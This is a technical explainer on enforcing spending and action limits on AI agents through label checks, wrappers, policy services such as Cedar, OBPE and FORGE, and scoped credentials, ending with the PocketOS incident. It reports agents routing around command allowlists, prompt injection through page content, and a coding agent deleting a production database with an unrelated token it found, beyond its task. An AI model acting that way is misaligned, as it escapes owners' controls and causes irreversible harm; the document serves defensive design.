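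Web pages can change while the model is deciding what to do. Item 10 might be a "Cancel" button when the model reads the page and a "Delete" button a moment later. Vardanyan's program attaches a version number to each reference, so that 1:10 means item 10 in the first snapshot of the page. If the version in the tool call doesn't match the current one, the program doesn't click.

The program also checks an element's label before clicking and, if it contains a word such as "refund", "delete", "transfer" or "password", blocks the click unless the user explicitly confirms it. Hidden text on the page may have led the model to choose that click, but it doesn't affect the code that searches the label. This check would be much harder to write for an agent that chooses a point on a screenshot, because a pair of coordinates has no label.

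Vardanyan gives no error rate for the check, which has some obvious weaknesses. A button that places an order may be labelled "Continue". A "Delete filter" button will cause a false alarm. Some buttons have no label, and applications such as Google Sheets draw much of their content without separate elements for the browser to describe.

The agent can also press keys, and Vardanyan notes that agents often turn to the keyboard when a click fails. A check written only into the click function wouldn't cover key presses. Vardanyan's system prompt tells the agent to try a "fundamentally different approach" after a failure, which helps on a badly built page but could also lead an agent to look for a way around a refusal. The program should apply the same rule to every tool that can activate a button.

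### Why a reliable check may not be enough

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, tested built-in checks in six coding agents, all running on the same model, GLM-5.2. They planted misleading material in 23 programming tasks, such as documentation that presented a harmful step as a requirement, and compared results with each check on and off. A list of permitted commands reduced the success rate of attacks from 98.1% to 50.0%, and a list of forbidden commands reduced it from 41.7% to 1.3%. The two tests used different tasks and attacks, so they don't show that a list of forbidden commands is safer.

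In one run, a check against a list of permitted commands blocked a harmful script. The agent then ran the script using a different command that was on the list. It didn't need the script, and in another run it finished the same task without it. The check worked as written, but it covered the names of commands rather than everything those commands could do.

Similar settings can also have very different effects in different products. A restriction on where the agent could write files reduced successful attacks from 40 out of 40 to none in Codex CLI. In Claude Code, 39 out of 40 succeeded with or without it. A customer who knows only that an agent "restricts file access" can't tell which result to expect.

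A check in the agent's program may not be running. Zhu and colleagues looked for ten security mechanisms in 40 coding agents and confirmed 205 cases in which an agent had one of them. In 109 of these cases, the mechanism was off until the user enabled it.

Confirmation dialogs also depend on the user, because the code reliably stops and waits but the person decides what happens next. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably for safe commands, but in the coding study people also became less careful with practice, rejecting about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Users can also turn the dialogs off, and a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with them off. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, disabled the permission prompts of four coding agents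 with launch options, while a gate he had placed outside the agents blocked every forbidden request that reached it.

A wrapper often shares a process, files and a key with the agent it is supposed to restrain. If the process stops, so does the check. The agent may be able to edit the check's settings, and if it can read the payment key, it may be able to bypass the check by contacting the bank directly instead of calling "pay". *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2025), a review of 85 papers, attributes the spread of faults between an agent's parts to weak isolation.

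How much this matters depends on the agent's tools. Vardanyan says the model can't override his safety check, which is reasonable for an agent that can only use web pages and can't edit its own program. A coding agent that can run arbitrary commands under the same user account needs stronger separation.

Proving that the code is correct doesn't remove these problems. Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, describe a system in which a language model writes a policy as code and a separate verifier tries to prove a statement of the form

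{P} code {Q},

which means that if condition P holds before the code runs, condition Q will hold afterwards. For the purchasing agent, Q might be "if the code allows the payment, the day's recorded total stays at or below $500". The agent's program then runs the verified code before each action. But in the researchers' experiments, another language model fills in the values that the code checks. If that model reads $1,800 on an invoice as $180, the verified code will approve the payment, and the proof will still be valid.

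### A $500 counter inside the program

Suppose the developer enforces the $500 rule with a counter in the purchasing agent's program. The counter starts each day at zero. Before each payment, the code adds the amount to the counter and refuses the payment if the result exceeds $500. Otherwise it saves the new total and calls the bank. In a single uninterrupted session that runs all day, this works for every payment made through "pay".

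If the program keeps the total only in memory, a restart erases it. For example, if the program crashes and restarts after the agent has spent $450, the counter goes back to zero and the agent can spend another $500, for a total of $950.

Parallel sessions cause the same problem without a crash. If three employees each open a session with the agent, the program creates three counters, and each allows $500. The company can spend $1,500 in a day even though every counter works perfectly. More generally, if the program creates k counters in a day, the limit is

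k × $500.

Forty counters would be enough to spend the whole $20,000 balance. The rule therefore caps the company's daily spending only if something else limits the number of sessions and restarts.

The developer can fix this by storing one total that every session uses. The program would then have to check the total and deduct the payment in a single step, so that two sessions can't both spend the same remaining $300. It would also have to keep the agent from editing the total, which is difficult if the agent can change any file that its program can. This is one reason to move the total into a separate policy service.

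### When a wrapper is the right place

Some rules depend on meaning and have no exact test. Baracaldo contrasts a list of forbidden words, which code can enforce, with a ban on hateful speech, which requires a model's judgment. She considers both methods adequate for their purposes and sometimes recommends using them together. Code can find social security numbers by their format, but finding private details with no fixed format requires a less exact method.

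A wrapper is well placed to make such judgments because it has access to the conversation. The bank knows the amount and the recipient of a payment, but not that the employee asked for toner. A second model in the wrapper can check whether the payment fits the request, and so might catch a $400 payment to the wrong supplier that a $500 limit would allow.

Wrappers can also catch mistakes while they are still easy to correct. When auto mode blocks an action, it tells the agent why, and the agent can then try something safer, so a false alarm usually requires only one more attempt. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode asks the user to step in. In the purchasing agent, an argument check could catch a misplaced decimal point and have the agent reread the invoice before the bank receives anything.

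Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves rather than rely on auto mode. For the purchasing agent, it would be sensible to have the wrapper check whether a purchase matches the employee's request, and to enforce the $500 limit in a component that counts every payment and that the agent can't alter.

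## Policy services: a separate program that decides on each tool call

A policy service is a program, separate from the agent's, that decides on each tool call. The purchasing agent's program sends it each payment, and the service checks the payment against its own rules and its own record of the day's spending. This record replaces the $500 counter in the agent's program, so three employees' sessions share one total, and restarting the agent doesn't reset it. The service preferably runs on a machine that the agent can't write to.

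*Four security principles for agentic AI systems*, a post from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, recommends starting agent security with fixed controls outside the agent. A separate program that compares two numbers never reads the web page that may have misled the model. AWS sells such a service, so it has an interest in recommending this approach. AWS also expects that specialised AI agents may one day replace some of the fixed rules, which would bring back the error rates of a second model.

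### One request, from interception to log

Suppose the agent writes a tool call to pay the toner supplier $180. The enforcement point intercepts the call and holds it. The enforcement point may be a gateway between the agent and all its tools, or code inside the agent's program.

The enforcement point then sends the decision point a query that lists the agent, the requested operation, the account and the arguments. The decision point usually needs further facts, called attributes, such as the day's total so far or whether the supplier is on an approved list. It evaluates the stored rules against the query and the attributes and returns an answer, usually "allow" or "deny". Some services can also hold the request until a person decides.

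The enforcement point forwards the payment to the bank only if the answer is "allow". If it is "deny", the agent gets a refusal. The service also logs the request and the decision. AWS notes that organisations wouldn't let employees edit their own audit logs, and that the same principle applies to agents.

### The $500 rule in Cedar

Developers can write the rules in an ordinary programming language, but specialised languages make them easier to review. Open Policy Agent is a general-purpose policy engine with a rule language called Rego. Cedar is an authorisation language that AWS released as open source. In Cedar, the $500 rule could look like this, with amounts in whole dollars:

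```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"purchasing",
  action == Action::"pay",
  resource == Account::"operating"
)
when {
  context.amount > 0 &&
  context.spent_today + context.amount <= 500
};
```

The first part names the agent, the operation and the account. The "when" part sets two conditions that must both hold. The amount comes from the tool call, and the service supplies "spent_today" from its own records. The first condition stops the agent from "paying" a negative amount, which would lower the day's total and allow more spending.

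On Tuesday morning the total is $0 and the agent asks to pay $180. Since 0 + 180 is at most 500, the rule permits the payment, and the service raises the total to $180. The agent then reads the supplier's page and asks to send the $2,000 deposit. That would bring the total to $2,180, so the second condition fails and the rule doesn't apply. No other rule permits the payment, so the service refuses it.

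Cedar only evaluates the rule. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) describes it as "stateless by design", meaning that it doesn't remember earlier requests. Some other component has to store the day's total, update it after each payment and supply it with the next query. If that component gets the total wrong, Cedar can make the wrong decision even though it applies the rule correctly.

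### Default deny and failing closed

The policy above has no rule that permits or forbids a $2,000 deposit, so the service refuses it. Refusing any call that no rule permits is called default deny. If a developer later gives the agent a "refund" tool, the agent can't use it until someone writes a rule that permits it.

Specialists from AWS and the SANS Institute recommend this approach in their 2026 guidance on agents, a chapter of the 2026 Cloud Security Exchange e-book (AWS, *Agentic security*). Help Net Security reports that they describe default deny at the tool call as the most critical architectural pattern for agent security, and name Cedar and Open Policy Agent as ways to apply it at scale. They would send high-impact actions to a person regardless of the system's confidence, and let low-impact actions run unattended when confidence is high.

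Default deny is expert advice rather than an experimental result, but it follows from Saltzer and Schroeder's argument for listing what is permitted. It still works when an attacker has taken over the prompt, provided the agent's requests go through the policy service. AWS warns that human reviewers who must approve every action start approving by reflex.

Using Cedar doesn't guarantee default deny. Mondl and colleagues wrote a set of policies for an agent that handles medical records, and it starts with this rule:

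```
permit (principal, action, resource);
```

The rule permits anyone to take any action on anything. The other rules in the set are "forbid" rules, which override it. A new "refund" tool would therefore work immediately unless someone had forbidden it. So a customer who hears that an agent "uses Cedar policies" doesn't know whether an action that nobody anticipated would be allowed.

Failing closed applies to a different situation, when the service can't produce an answer because it has crashed, lost its connection or failed to load its rules. A service that fails closed refuses the action. Mondl and colleagues' system does this, putting safety ahead of availability. The disadvantage is that the purchasing agent can't buy anything while the service is down.

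A service can also fail open without any visible error if some of its data is missing. Two of the medical-records rules require the user to confirm a change before the agent writes it to a patient's record, and both check the same true-or-false value, "pending_write_confirmed". One blocks the write unless the value is true, while the other blocks it only if the value is present and false. If the component that supplies the value isn't running, the first rule blocks every write and the second blocks none.

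The $500 rule could go wrong in the same way. As written above, it permits no payments when "spent_today" is missing. A developer might instead permit all payments and forbid those that exceed the limit "if a total is available". Both versions treat ordinary payments the same way when the total is available, but the second lets every payment through when it is missing.

### A ceiling set by the data's owner

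In a large company, the finance department is responsible for the account, but another team may have built the purchasing agent, and both may have a say in what the agent can do. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) describes a design called Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement (OBPE) that determines whose rules take priority. The owner of the data or account writes an owner policy, which limits what any agent may do. The team that builds an agent can add an agent policy, which can only restrict the agent further.

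If Π_S is the result of applying the owner policy alone, Π_S,A the result of applying both policies, and T(Π) the set of exchanges that a result allows, the rule is

T(Π_S,A) ⊆ T(Π_S).

An agent policy can't allow anything that the owner policy refuses. For a spending limit, the service takes the smaller number. If finance allows $500 and the agent's builder sets $200, the limit is $200. If the builder sets $5,000, the limit is still $500. For lists of permitted fields, the service keeps only the fields that appear in both.

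OBPE runs as a proxy between the agent and the systems it uses. The platform attaches the agent's identity to each call where the agent can't change it, so the agent can't escape its narrower policy by claiming another identity. A connector translates the call into terms that the policy covers, such as "update this record". The proxy then denies the call, permits it or holds it for an outside decision. Before permitting a call, it may narrow the request, for example by limiting a search to one project. The proxy also removes records and fields that the agent shouldn't receive from the response and masks sensitive text in the rest.

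Millstone and colleagues tested a simplified version on 71 tasks with simulated copies of Jira, which companies use to track work, and ServiceNow, which handles IT requests. Four models from Anthropic and OpenAI attempted the tasks in a total of 3,621 trials. In the main comparison, the agents had six written rules about handling data, either alone or with OBPE.

| Outcome | Written rules only | Written rules and OBPE |
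|---|---|---|
| Protected data reached the model | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| An exact protected value appeared in the answer | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| A forbidden change took effect | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| At least one of these failures | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Requested task fulfilled | 79.1% | 60.9% |

When the researchers gave each family of related tasks equal weight, the reduction in failures was 41.2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 27.7 to 54.9.

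Most of the 57.6% comes from protected data reaching the model. This measure favours OBPE, because without a proxy a tool returns the whole record, and the trial counts as a failure even if the model doesn't reveal the data. The rows for leaked values and forbidden changes are a better guide to the harm to expect from relying on written rules alone. Those rates are much lower, but OBPE also reduced them to almost nothing.

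The fall in completed tasks looks worse than it is because the scoring counted as unfulfilled the 12 of 71 tasks that the policy required OBPE to refuse or hold. The agents fulfilled 71.7% of the 54 tasks in which OBPE altered a request or response, and 90.0% of the five it left unchanged. Five tasks are too few to show how often such a proxy would interfere with ordinary work.

The researchers also tested a model wrapper, in which a second model reviewed the agent's answers. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the failure rate was 58.6% with the reviewer and 0.0% with OBPE. The reviewer read the answers only after the tools had run, so it could withhold an answer but couldn't undo a change or take back data the agent had already received.

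OBPE could not stop agents from inferring hidden data. Across 1,065 trials with the full system, four answers contained an email address that the proxy had kept from the agent. The agents had worked it out from the person's name and the organisation's usual address format. In another trial, an agent searched on the hidden email field and reported two matches for "@partner", then one each for "yara" and "singh". The proxy hid the addresses each time, but the match counts revealed part of what they contained.

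The experiment doesn't directly test a rule like the $500 limit. Millstone and colleagues designed a check on totals that build up over several actions, but the version they released doesn't run it.

### Rules that depend on earlier events

Some rules need more history than a running total provides. For example, whether an agent may email a summary to an outsider can depend on which files it read first. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, a system that tracks such dependencies. It records messages, tool calls and tool results in an event graph, where an arrow from one event to another means that the first may have influenced the second.

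The rules are in Datalog, a logic language originally for databases. These are three of the rules in the main example, slightly simplified:

```
Tainted(e) :- UntrustedInput(e).
Tainted(e) :- DependsOn(e, f), Tainted(f).
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

The sign ":-" means "if", and the commas mean "and". An event is tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on another tainted event. Because the second rule refers to itself, it can follow dependency chains of any length. The last rule blocks a message to an outsider if the message depends on both untrusted input and secret data.

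Suppose an agent reads a vendor's document containing a hidden instruction, opens a confidential file and then tries to email the vendor. The graph links the email to both the document and the file, so FORGE blocks it. If the agent had read only the document, the same rules would not block the email.

When the agent attempts an action, FORGE finds the message that led to it and waits until the graph includes everything that may have influenced it. It then collects facts about the action, the caller's identity and the earlier events, and applies the rules. If the rules produce both "allow" and "deny", FORGE denies the action. If they produce neither, it uses the operator's default. The rules are written in Datalog, which always reaches an answer on a finite set of facts, and does so quickly enough for this purpose. With 32 agents running at once, the median decision took 0.19 milliseconds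 at the monitor.

How much FORGE interferes with an agent's work depends on the rules. In AgentDojo, a set of office, banking and travel tasks with prompt-injection attacks, the researchers compared two FORGE policies with simpler defences. All the agents ran on GPT-4o and received the user's request again after each batch of tool results, which itself helps against attacks.

| Additional defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
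|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 14.1% |
| A model selects the permitted tools | 73.4% | 3.1% |
| FORGE, strict information-flow policy | 33.2% | 0.6% |
| FORGE, rules on the source of each argument | 62.5% | 0.9% |

The strict policy forbids consequential actions once the agent has untrusted content in its context. The purchasing agent has to read a supplier's page to learn the price of toner, so under this policy it could never pay. The other policy checks whether the user asked for the action and whether details such as the recipient come from an acceptable source. It could allow the $180 payment and refuse the $2,000 deposit. Even so, it reduced task completion by about 21 percentage points, compared with about 10 for the simpler tool filter, which let more attacks through.

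Narrower rules can help an agent do its job. Palumbo and colleagues turned an airline's written rules on bookings and refunds into Datalog and tested three models as customer-service agents. The average success rate rose from 74.7% to 81.5%, although it fell slightly for one model. In a similar test with a retailer's rules, it rose from 86.3% to 87.4%. When FORGE refuses an action, it returns an explanation so the agent can correct its mistake. OBPE returns only a generic failure, which reveals less about the policy but gives the agent less information for correcting its mistake.

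In another test, a group of agents had to get a supervisor's approval before querying a government database of drug labels. Without FORGE, they made 40 unauthorised queries in 15 trials. With FORGE, no unauthorised queries went through. It refused 40 queries, after which the agents asked for approval and tried again, and they still reached the correct answer in all 15 trials.

### Which rules a monitor can enforce

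Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) examines the limits of such systems. It considers mechanisms that watch a program as it runs and stop it when its next step would break a rule. Schneider proved that they can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that some bad thing never happens. Whether a run breaks such a rule must depend on that run alone, and every violation must occur at a definite point, after which no later step can correct it.

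The $500 limit meets these conditions. Schneider described monitors as security automata, machines that move from one state to another as the program acts. For the purchasing agent, the state is the day's total s. When the agent asks to pay x dollars,

if s + x ≤ 500, the new state is s + x; otherwise, stop.

A monitor that can only stop actions can't enforce the rule "The agent must eventually pay every valid invoice." However long an invoice has gone unpaid, the agent might still pay it tomorrow, so no finite record shows a violation. The monitor also can't make the agent pay. A company that wants a guarantee of this kind needs something else, such as a scheduled job that pays overdue invoices.

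A monitor also can't fully enforce "a supplier must learn nothing about our budget from the agent's behaviour". Testing this rule requires comparing runs that differ only in the size of the budget to see whether the supplier could tell them apart, but a monitor observes only the run in progress. OBPE has the same difficulty, even though it can alter requests and responses as well as stop them, unlike Schneider's monitors. In the trial with the hidden email addresses, every search complied with the policy, but the pattern of the counts revealed the information.

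A designer can replace such a rule with a stricter one that a monitor can enforce. For example, FORGE's rule against sending messages that depend on untrusted input and secret data blocks a message that may contain a secret, whether or not it does. This is one reason information-flow policies tend to block legitimate work, as the strict policy did in AgentDojo.

### Translating written instructions into Cedar

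Companies usually write their rules in prose, and someone has to turn them into code. Mondl and colleagues at the security company Sondera built a system that does this with language models. One model drafts Cedar rules from an agent's instructions, its tool descriptions and any policy documents. An ordinary program checks the draft for syntax errors, contradictions and rules that have no effect, and a second model checks whether it matches the original text. The first model revises the draft until it is good enough.

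Mondl and colleagues tried the system on an 88-rule policy for agents that work with electronic medical records. Another research group had written the policy and enforced 23 of its rules with hand-written code. Mondl and colleagues checked recordings of agents working under that code against their own Cedar rules. None of the 300 recorded runs on ordinary tasks had broken the 23 hand-coded rules, but the Cedar rules would have blocked 167 of the runs.

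The researchers reasonably take this as evidence that their rules cover more of the policy, but the figures also suggest that an agent would find it hard to work under these rules. In 86 of the 300 runs the agent tried to write to a patient's record, and the Cedar rules blocked 85 of those runs. They also blocked 82 runs in which the agent didn't try to write anything. The two rules that fired most often across all the tests, 416 times each, required the user's confirmation before a write. An agent that asked for confirmation might have completed its task, but a replay of old recordings can't show this. The team also had a model copy restrictions from the earlier system's code, so not all the rules come from the written policy.

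Mondl and colleagues report from their field testing that friction is a critical problem. People in high-stakes settings tend to write policies that are too restrictive. If the agent then becomes much less useful, developers may turn the protection off, so a strict policy can end up giving less protection than a moderate one.

Comments in the researchers' code show how translating a written policy into Cedar can change its meaning. The written policy tells the agent to retrieve only what it needs. In Cedar, this became a ban on requesting more than 50 records at a time, a number the researchers chose. The limit applies whether or not the agent needs the records, so it can allow an unnecessary request and block a necessary one. An earlier version of the rule listed specific large numbers and missed others, such as 75 and 1,000. Another early rule contradicted the written policy by blocking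 urgent orders even when the user had asked for one.

"Spend at most $500 a day" could go wrong in a similar way. A translator might write only

```
context.amount <= 500
```

as the condition. This is valid Cedar and contradicts nothing, so the automatic checks would accept it. But it limits each payment rather than the day's total, and the agent could empty the $20,000 account with 40 payments of $500. The second model might notice the missing total, or it might not. A person could find the error by testing the rule with two $300 payments, one after the other.

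### Requests that avoid the service and data that mislead it

A policy service can refuse only the requests it receives. Baracaldo therefore calls for enforcement points that nobody can circumvent, and designs differ in how closely they meet this requirement. FORGE has a separate monitor, but it intercepts actions through code inserted into the agent's program where the program calls tools or sends web requests. It doesn't intercept network connections that the agent's code opens in other ways. In OBPE, the proxy keeps the credential for the system behind it, so a request that bypasses the proxy arrives without a credential unless the agent has another one.

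Some effects don't involve a tool call. In many of the attacks that the AgentDojo benchmark scored as successful, FORGE had blocked every harmful call. Excluding those attacks lowered the attack success rate for the policy on argument sources from 0.9% to 0.2%. The remaining attacks worked through the agent's final answer to the user, which FORGE did not check.

A service can also make a wrong decision because it has wrong or incomplete information. Suppose the "pay" tool accepts a currency as well as an amount, and the developer forgets to pass the currency to the policy service. The agent asks to pay 450 British pounds. The service reads the amount as $450 and allows the payment, although it is worth more than $500. Millstone and colleagues say their guarantee does not cover any field that the connector leaves out.

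Describing tools accurately takes a lot of work, especially when the service also has to check their responses. Many agents connect to tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Millstone and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of 1,856 tools on 100 popular MCP servers, in which only 234 came with a formal description of what they return. For the others, someone has to write the description and update it whenever the tool changes.

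The medical-records rules require the user to confirm an allergy check before the agent orders medication. Cedar receives the confirmation as a true-or-false value, which a separate program sets by searching the user's messages for words such as "allergy", "reviewed" and "none". If that program misreads a message, Cedar will permit an order that nobody has checked.

Errors can also arise after the decision. In 116 trials of the main OBPE comparison, the policy engine worked correctly, but the simulated database failed to process a query properly after the proxy had added the policy's restrictions. In 65 of these trials, the database applied a broader filter than the policy required. Excluding the affected trials changed the overall reduction only slightly, from 41.2 to 40.5 percentage points.

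### Two payments at the same moment

The $500 rule can also fail when several requests arrive together. Suppose nobody has spent anything yet that day, and two employees each ask the agent for a $300 purchase at nearly the same time. The service handles the requests in parallel.

| Step | First request | Second request | Stored total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Service reads a total of $0 | | $0 |
| 2 | | Service reads a total of $0 | $0 |
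| 3 | 0 + 300 ≤ 500, so Cedar permits it | | $0 |
| 4 | | 0 + 300 ≤ 500, so Cedar permits it | $0 |
| 5 | Bank pays; service stores 0 + 300 | | $300 |
| 6 | | Bank pays; service stores 0 + 300 | $300 |

Programmers call this a race, because the result depends on which steps happen first. Cedar answered both queries correctly, but the company has spent $600. The stored total is also wrong, because the second update overwrote the first. According to that total, $200 of the day's limit remains, so the agent can make another $200 purchase and bring the day's spending to $800.

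To prevent this, the service can check and update the total in a single database command:

```
UPDATE budget
SET spent = spent + 300
WHERE day = '2026-10-06' AND spent + 300 <= 500;
```

The database makes one change to this record at a time. The first request raises the total from $0 to $300. The second would raise it to $600, so the condition fails and the database changes nothing. The service sends a payment to the bank only if the command changed the record.

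This reserves the money before the bank pays. If the bank declines the payment, the service can subtract the $300 it added. If the bank doesn't reply, the service must keep the reservation until it finds out what happened, because the payment may have gone through. An employee may therefore have to wait to make a purchase that was within the limit.

Millstone and colleagues' guarantees require, among other conditions, that when a decision depends on past events, the service makes the decisions for a given account and period one at a time. FORGE's wait for the event graph to catch up doesn't ensure this by itself. It covers only events that may have influenced an action, and two payments from separate sessions may not have influenced each other, so FORGE could check each before the other appears in the graph.

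Companies often run several copies of an important service so that it keeps working if one fails. All the copies have to use the same stored total, or each will allow its own $500, as the agent's separate sessions did.

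## Credentials and network access: what the agent is able to reach

If the purchasing agent can read the company's bank key, it can bypass the policy service and contact the bank directly. The bank still checks what the key allows, and the company's network can block the connection.

A company can restrict which keys an agent can use and which systems it can contact without predicting what the model will do. But people have to choose these settings, and they may not discover a mistake until the agent has acted on it. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted a company's production database with a key that the founder had created to manage web addresses. In July, Anthropic reported that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations from test environments that should have had no internet access.

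### How a bank checks a key

The key the payment code attaches is usually a token, a long string of characters issued by the bank. Most are bearer tokens, which the bank accepts from anyone who presents them. The bank can't tell from the token whether an employee, a scheduled script or an agent sent the request.

The bank first establishes that the token is genuine, either by looking it up in its records or by verifying a digital signature. It then checks that the token hasn't expired and that nobody has revoked it. Finally, it compares the request with the token's scope, which is the set of operations it allows, and with the resources those operations may affect. It accepts a request for operation o on resource r at time t only if

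t < expiry, o ∈ scope, and r ∈ resources.

A token might allow payments from the operating account until the end of the month. The bank would reject a request to pay from the payroll account (wrong resource) or to close the operating account (wrong operation). The check is deterministic, like a Cedar rule, but the bank performs it, so the agent can't avoid it by bypassing the company's software.

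Railway, a company that hosts other companies' applications and databases, offers several kinds of token. Railway's *Public API* describes them as follows.

| Token | What it reaches | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|
| Account token | Everything its owner can reach, in every workspace | Personal scripts, local development |
| Workspace token | One workspace | Automation that a team shares |
| Project token | One environment in one project | Deployments |
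| OAuth token | Whatever the user approves | Other companies' applications |

An environment is a separate copy of an application. Customers use the "production" copy, and developers try out changes in a "staging" copy.

OAuth is a standard that lets a user give an application limited access to an account without handing over a password. On Railway's consent screen, the user picks which workspaces or projects to share, and the application asks for access as a viewer, a member or an administrator. According to Railway's guide for AI agents, asking for a higher level than the user's own role doesn't raise the user's access. The application therefore gets only the overlap:

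what the application may do = what the user approved ∩ what the user may do.

With delegated identity, an agent acts on a user's behalf and within that user's permissions. This prevents a junior employee's agent from acting as an administrator, but it does much less to restrict an agent that works for an administrator who approves everything.

Railway's OAuth access tokens expire after an hour, but an application can also get a refresh token and exchange it for new access tokens. If the user withdraws consent, the refresh token stops working immediately, but an existing access token can remain valid for up to an hour. Expiry helps most with keys that people have lost or forgotten. It does little to limit what an agent can do with a valid key, since a deletion or a payment takes only seconds.

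### Operations and amounts

A credential's scopes usually specify which operations it permits. A bank can issue a key that reads balances but can't make payments, and a trading exchange can issue one that buys and sells but can't withdraw funds. This can be a strong guarantee, because the exchange will refuse any withdrawal attempted with that key, however the agent words the request.

Few keys can include a spending limit such as "$500 a day". A key's list of permitted operations doesn't change as the agent spends money, so the bank would also have to keep a running total of spending for each key.

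Limits on the number of requests don't restrict what each request can do. Railway limits Pro plan customers to 10,000 requests an hour to protect its service from overload, but a single request can delete a database. Similarly, a limit of ten payments an hour wouldn't stop the purchasing agent from sending the whole $20,000 in one payment.

Rich Authorization Requests, an extension of OAuth, lets a token carry finer details, such as the amount and recipient of a payment. If the employee approves $180 for the toner supplier, the token can't be used for a $2,000 deposit. However, the bank has to support the extension, and something still has to add up the approvals, because three tokens for $180 each would allow $540.

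A key can also be too broad for the task even when its scope is right for the agent's job. Millstone and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to summarise the issues in one engineering project but has a key that can read many. The receiving system accepts every read, although the task involves only one project. Finer OAuth permissions can narrow the key, and so can token exchange, which swaps one token for another that works with a particular resource. For this to work, the service that issues tokens needs information about the agent's task, and every receiving system has to enforce the restriction.

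### Limits on a key and limits on an account

Suppose the purchasing agent's bank offers keys with a daily limit, and the company gives the agent a key limited to $500 a day. Attaching the limit to the key makes sense because the finance director can keep a separate key with no such limit, and the company can revoke the agent's key without affecting anyone else.

The disadvantage is that each key has its own limit, just as each session did when the agent's program kept the count. An agent that can use three departments' keys, each limited to $500 a day, can spend $1,500 a day, whereas a $500 daily limit on the account would cap the total across all keys.

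Permissions add up across keys too. If the agent can read keys k₁ to kₙ, and A(k) is the set of actions that key k allows, its credentials let it do everything in

A(k₁) ∪ A(k₂) ∪ … ∪ A(kₙ).

Giving an agent a narrow key doesn't limit what it can reach if a broad key is already on the same computer. This matters most for coding agents, which can search files and run commands. A vendor may truthfully say "our agent uses a read-only key" while the agent's computer also holds a key that can delete everything.

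### The confused deputy

A key check can succeed even when the person behind a request has no right to the result. Norm Hardy described this problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), using an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare offered its customers a compiler, which translates code into a form a computer can run. The compiler recorded statistics about its use in a system folder, so the operating system let it write to any file there, including the company's billing records.

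Customers could ask the compiler to save debugging information in a file of their choice, and one of them gave the name of the billing file. The customer had no permission to change that file, but the operating system accepted the write because the compiler was allowed to write to that folder, and the billing records were overwritten. The compiler used the same permissions for its own work and for its customers' requests, so nothing checked whether the customer could write to the billing file.

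David C was referring to this problem when he described language models as "inherently confusable". The toner supplier has no authority to take $2,000 from the company's account, but the agent does. If the supplier's page persuades the agent to send a deposit, the bank pays it because the request has a valid key, a permitted operation and the right account number.

Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference to a resource that includes the permission to use it. The customer would hand the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler would use only that capability to write the output. A customer without permission to change the billing file could not give the compiler a capability for that file.

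The purchasing agent's program could do something similar by obtaining a new token for each purchase. An employee's request for toner would produce a token for one payment of at most $180 to the toner supplier, and nothing on a web page could expand what the token allows. This is harder when the agent has to find the supplier and price itself, because the program can't put those details in the token beforehand. It also fails if the agent holds several tokens and the model chooses among them, since a hostile page can influence that choice. Ordinary code has to match each payment to the request that authorised it.

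### Giving the agent the key or keeping it in a proxy

The simplest way to let an agent make payments is to put the bank key in its program's settings. An agent that can run commands can usually read those settings. The key may then enter the prompt, and the agent may include it in an email, a log or published code. If the key is a bearer token, anyone who finds it can use it from another computer until it expires or someone revokes it.

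The company can instead keep the key in a proxy on a separate machine. The agent's program sends the proxy a request to pay the toner supplier $180. The proxy identifies the agent, checks the request, attaches the bank key and contacts the bank. It then returns the result without the key.

| Event | Key in the agent's program | Key in a proxy |
|---|---|---|
| A web page persuades the agent to reveal its settings | The attacker may get the bank key | The settings contain no bank key |
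| The agent contacts the bank directly | The bank accepts the request | The bank rejects the request |
| The agent requests a harmful payment that the rules allow | The bank pays | The bank pays |
| An attacker takes over the machine that holds the key | The attacker gets this agent's key | The attacker may get the keys for many agents |

The proxy's answers for the second event hold only if the agent has no other key. The third event shows why hiding the key isn't enough. A proxy that attaches the key to every request it receives is a confused deputy, because the agent can request anything the key allows. The proxy needs its own rules, such as those in a policy service.

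It also needs a reliable way to identify the agent, as OBPE has. The agent can still do only what both the policy and the key allow. If someone accidentally deletes the $500 rule, an agent whose key only permits payments still can't close the account.

### The deletion at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and customer records. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted its production database on Railway. The founder, Crane, gives a detailed account of his side in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

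Cursor's agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment when it came across a credential mismatch. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database's files, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. It looked for a token that would let it delete the volume and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses of PocketOS's services.

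The agent then sent Railway a single request with the token, the operation "volumeDelete" and the identifier of the volume that held the production data. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

The agent had been given written rules. When Crane asked why it had deleted the volume, it quoted a rule against "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user requested them, and said it had violated every principle it was given. Crane presents this answer as a confession, but it is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because the model wrote it afterwards, and models can give plausible explanations that don't match what caused their behaviour. The quoted rule was also about Git, which tracks changes to code, and not about databases.

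The request passed every step of Railway's check. The token was genuine and had not expired. Because it was an account token, it could be used to delete volumes and reach the production environment. Railway's own write-up, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the system treated the request like one from an ordinary script.

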